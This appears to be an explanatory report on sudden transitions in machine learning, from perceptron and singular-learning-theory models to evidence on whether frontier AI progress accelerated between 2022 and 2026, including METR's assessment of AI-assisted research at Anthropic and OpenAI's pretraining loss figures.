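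A student that shares a fraction q of the teacher's weights disagrees with it on a fraction ε = arccos(2q − 1)/π of inputs. There are about e^(N·H(q)) such students, where H(q) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q). After r examples per weight, the average number that still fit every example is

e^(N·[H(q) + r·ln(1 − ε)])

For q = 0.85, the bracket is +0.07 at r = 1.2 and −0.015 at r = 1.5. With 1,000 weights, that means about e^72 wrong students at r = 1.2 and practically none at r = 1.5. Students that are almost right are eliminated sooner because there are fewer of them. At q = 0.99, the bracket is already negative at r = 1. The learner therefore can't approach the right answer gradually. The last wrong students to be eliminated still disagree with the teacher on about a quarter of inputs, so the error then falls from about a quarter to zero.

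This average count puts the switch at r ≈ 1.45. An exact calculation gives about 1.25, because a few unusual sets of examples inflate the average. The jump occurs only when the weights are restricted to two values, since the error falls gradually if they can take any value. The jump is also a change in which students fit the examples, and a training algorithm might not find the right student even when it is the only one that still fits.

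Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, applies similar reasoning to neural networks with continuous weights. It describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights according to how well they fit n examples. The probability near a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where the free energy is approximately

F = n·L + λ·ln n

L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The second term arises because n examples determine each weight that matters to within about 1/√n. If d weights matter, the volume of good settings shrinks as n^(−d/2), which adds (d/2)·ln n to F. So in simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that have to take particular values.

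Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 10 higher. The learner prefers the complex solution once

0.01·n > 10·ln n

which happens at n ≈ 9,100. The odds move from 9 to 1 for the simple solution to 9 to 1 for the complex one between about 8,900 and 9,400 examples. Neither solution changes in that interval, but the learner's behaviour switches from one to the other. The exact position is sensitive to what the formula leaves out. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) points out that smaller terms can affect the competition, and here a constant of 10 in F would move the switch by about 1,100 examples.

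*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a network that squeezes six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Its solutions form regular polygons, with one corner for each number it keeps. A pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, while a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because it fixes three more weights. As the number of examples grew, the Bayesian learner switched between polygons as predicted.

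Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and during a run the number of training steps grows but the amount of data may not. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, the loss fell in sudden steps while their estimate of λ rose in matching ones. They suggest that a Bayesian transition underlies each change. The matching steps are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. Grokking doesn't fit this idea as easily, because the network first memorises answers and later learns a rule that needs smaller weights. To explain that order, we also need to know how fast each solution forms, which free energy alone doesn't tell us.

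### Which predictions hold up in language models

The quanta model has been tested the most directly. Michaud and colleagues measured losses on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. For six of the models, average loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. They left out a seventh, larger model that broke the trend. If quanta explain this exponent, learning ten times as many quanta would remove only 17 per cent of the excess loss.

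The loss on individual tokens sometimes dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it improved across several. The researchers interpret a sharp drop as one quantum and gradual progress as the combined effect of many. Because the theory allows both explanations, it can fit almost any curve. They also had only one run per size, so some sharp drops could be noise.

They then looked for the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights of the smallest model would have to change to improve each prediction. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The exponent α = 0.083 implies that group sizes should fall with rank as k^(−1.08), and the measured exponent was −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which allows α to be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. When they applied the method to the parity tasks, where they knew the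 true exponent was −1.4, it returned −1.1. These results weakly support the predicted frequencies, and they don't show that the model learned each skill all at once. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation.

Yang and colleagues' theory implies that a nonlinearity weakens abstraction in the activity that passes through it. They tested this on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google. Removing one nonlinear step near the end of the network raised the abstraction score for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. Probes generalised as well or better for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. They tested a finished model, so the result doesn't test the predicted rise and fall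 during training, which they checked only in small networks.

Arora and Goyal start from scaling laws measured on real language models, but they assume the link between loss and skills. The formulas for linear networks, the perceptron's threshold and the polygon transitions come from settings much simpler than language. Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning in photographs of faces, with one exception that they attribute to an imbalance between men and women in the data. They caution against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

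Lubana and colleagues propose using Pythia's saved checkpoints to test percolation on ordinary text. Researchers would have to identify the structure that several improving tasks share and find a way to measure it directly. They could then try to predict when those tasks will improve in a separate training run.

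## Breaks in the trend among frontier models, 2022 to 2026

Outside researchers can't run experiments like these on frontier models, the most capable of their time, because developers keep the training data and saved checkpoints private. They rely instead on benchmark scores, release dates and the few internal figures that companies publish. These records show that progress sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and again between late 2025 and early 2026.

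### Two lines instead of one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures. The first was its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The second was the logarithm of the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR of how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Taking the logarithm makes steady exponential growth appear as a straight line. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML V2, where models write code under tight limits.

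To build the mathematics index, Epoch had to put tests of different difficulty on one scale. It estimated an ability θ for each model from

chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 succeed 50, 73 and 88 per cent of the time.

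The team then compared eight kinds of trend, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each one to the models released up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. A very flexible curve can fit any set of past scores without being any better at predicting new ones.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

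This is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weaker evidence that the acceleration came at a break. On each of the three measures, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. There was also little data to test them on, since reasoning models had existed for less than two years when Epoch published its analysis in April 2026.

The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work either. The three measures that show it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. WeirdML, which shows no break, gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted in recent training. However, it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

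### Measuring models that outgrow the test

Time horizons make the acceleration look dramatic. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several leading models, from which one can work out the average doubling time between them:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
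| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The estimate in the last row is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. If the true figure was 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months, which is longer than before, but it was about six weeks if the true figure was 66 hours.

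The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is an enormous gain in what models can do, but it doesn't show whether the underlying ability jumped, because a score limited to between 0 and 100 per cent rises fastest in the middle of its range even when ability rises steadily. If all the problems were equally difficult and θ rose at a constant rate, with a = 1, the score would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about nine of the 14 months.

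### Abilities attached to loss levels

Pretraining loss doesn't run out of room in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI published its figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on held-out code from the company's own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, linked several levels of loss to new abilities. The middle column below converts each loss into e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

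| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

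The differences in prediction look small next to the differences in ability, but small gains per token add up over a long program or proof, so the table can't show whether a new mechanism appeared.

OpenAI attached the abilities to the first four levels only after seeing what its models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, says, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Because there is only one model at each level, the abilities match release date, training compute or anything else that changed between models just as well as they match the levels. Du and colleagues had better support for their threshold at 2.2, because models of several sizes reached it on the same data.

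The last row is a forecast that is hard to test because it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive new result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. A stricter forecast would specify the ability in advance and include the prediction that a model at 0.73 won't have it.

According to thezvi, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokeniser, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If loss largely determines ability, the two models should have similar abilities after similar further training. If they don't, the levels in the table may describe OpenAI's series of models more than a general rule.

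### A loss curve that steepened sevenfold

OpenAI's figures also show a break in the trend over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

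A scaling law gives a sense of how unusual this is. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.88 by 0.022 would take about 1.7 times as much compute, while lowering it by 0.156 would take about 50 times as much. The exponent for OpenAI's code may be quite different, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, if compute keeps growing at a constant rate and nothing else changes, the loss should fall more and more slowly. Unless the curve is misleading, the inputs or the methods must have changed.

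The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but this is less of a problem for comparing models, because they all predict the same text and an unusually hard passage tends to raise every model's loss. The larger risk is that one company's code doesn't represent text in general.

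A change of tokeniser could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser and GPT-4o another, and thezvi raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Suppose the old tokeniser cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokeniser cuts the same file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.01 per token. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide some of the progress after GPT-4, making the early part of the curve too flat and exaggerating the later acceleration. It couldn't produce a steep fall among models that share the new tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested reporting the loss per byte of text, which would largely avoid the problem.

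The choice of baseline matters more. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, and GPT-4 a year later. The 2026 rate is about twice that, though two models are too few for a trend. The sevenfold figure comes from a baseline that includes the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

There are ordinary explanations for that stretch. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies had reportedly stopped seeing enough return from larger pretraining runs, and many people found GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. On this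 account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used the computing capacity that had built up meanwhile for a few larger runs.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If this is right, the rate since February 2026 partly reflects a backlog and may slow once the company has used it up.

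### A break that the loss doesn't show

OpenAI's loss curve was almost flat during the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, which had a capability score of 127, with the reasoning model o3, which scored 149. The two models had almost the same pretraining loss, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference in their scores.

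Pretraining loss doesn't reflect such gains, because developers measure it on the base model. OpenAI and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) both list this among the metric's weaknesses. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time.

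The two breaks at OpenAI therefore seem to have different immediate causes. In 2024 its models became much more capable with little change in how well they predicted text. In 2026 their text prediction began to improve quickly. The idea that models crossed one threshold and then sped up doesn't fit this record well.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR had unusual access to a second company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal benchmark scores, training records and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the excerpts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they judged overall that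 progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its researchers guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. But they present the estimate as subjective and very uncertain, and they think other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a similar response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much.

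The staff's own estimates were far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated in informal polls that AI made them around 12 times as productive, about double their estimate for another model a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

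Whether Anthropic's record shows a jump, a steeper slope or both depends on which models one includes. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at the Mythos model and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, make that reading much harder to defend. dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. The choice between these descriptions therefore depends on a few recent data points, some of which may not be independent, since dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased entries are checkpoints of the same pretrained models as two public releases.

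METR says its figure could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure could also be too low for the future if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the timing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic got it later. In the ordinary ECI, the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had a break of about the same size, a doubling of the slope, in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break, since coding agents weren't good enough then. The explanation would also fit METR's remark about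 other causes in late 2025. It's less clear that it can explain the unreleased models of mid-2026, and the public data for each company are sparse and noisy.

An industry-wide trend can also steepen without any company speeding up. The frontier at any date is the highest score that any company has reached. If company A leads but gains 10 points a year and company B gains 15, the frontier rises by 10 points a year until B overtakes A, and by 15 afterwards. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in the revenue of AI companies. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI kept growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up because Anthropic made up a larger share of the total.

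Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Heavy use of AI for coding evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress on an index, though the companies use different indices. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

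### Discoveries and everyday work

If models had improved at everything at once, one might expect discoveries to speed up across many fields. In METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush compared the rate of public discoveries before and after January 2026. They found sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some in mathematics and no clear change in algorithm optimisation.

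Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The count for the Firefox browser rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 in 2026 by 4 August, although only 11 per cent of the 2026 entries credit AI. These counts reflect effort as well as ability, because people find more flaws when they spend more money looking. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

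Progress in mathematics was harder to judge. AI had helped solve three problems from long-standing lists during 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration because few problems on such lists are solved in any year. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their importance.

One of the flat series changed within weeks. METR had found no acceleration in the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. In late November it published a proof that no method can do better and formalised the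 exponent in the proof-checking program Lean, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Nothing in the earlier trend suggested that such a large drop was coming. However, the result does not show that the model's ability changed abruptly, because earlier models may have come close.

Ordinary work has changed more slowly than benchmark scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on time horizons with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. Real tasks were messier, and models handled much shorter ones than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. This fits Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be strongest where a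 program can check the answer.

### Why a steeper trend need not mean a new mechanism

The slope of a trend over time depends on two things. Let effective compute be the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Then, as long as ability depends only on effective compute,

ability gained per year = (ability gained per tenfold increase in effective compute) × (tenfold increases per year)

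Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to an index. If a developer increases effective compute about 3.2 times a year, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, the index rises by 5 points a year. If the developer then speeds up to a tenfold increase each year, the index rises by 10 points a year. The trend over time bends sharply at that point, but the way the models work need not have changed, because the index still follows the same straight line when plotted against effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

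A regime shift inside the model would have to appear in the relation between inputs and abilities, or in the model's internal activity. The calendar can't reveal it alone, and it might not show up on the calendar at all if it affects one skill among many. Four causes could each have produced some of the breaks:

| Possible cause | Effect on pretraining loss | Evidence from 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
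| More pretraining compute | Lowers it | OpenAI gives it part of the credit for 2026. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic |
| Better pretraining methods | Lowers it | OpenAI credits long-term research, and gw suggests that two years of it arrived together |
| Reinforcement learning and longer answers | None on the base model | o3 far outscored GPT-4o at a similar loss |
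| AI help with research | Lowers it if the research improves pretraining | METR thinks it caused most of the current acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI gives it a smaller role in its own |

These causes also affect one another. AI help with research produces better methods sooner, so the two aren't competing explanations. More compute allows more experiments as well as larger models. Hiring could also speed up research, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions it as another possible contributor at Anthropic.

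Reinforcement learning is the cause most likely to involve a change of mechanism, since reasoning models visibly work through problems differently. But the 2024 jump in scores would look the same whether training created new abilities or made latent ones reliable. The controlled experiments with repeated attempts and known pretraining data are much more direct evidence on that question than any trend line.

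METR pointed out in a July 2026 note that crediting faster progress to research done by AI also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and from training compute. Measures of progress also lag, because a research improvement affects scores only after someone trains a model with it. The companies have the data needed to separate these contributions. METR's report on Anthropic broke the company's progress down into compute, data and algorithms, but Anthropic removed that breakdown from the public version, saying the details could help others go faster.
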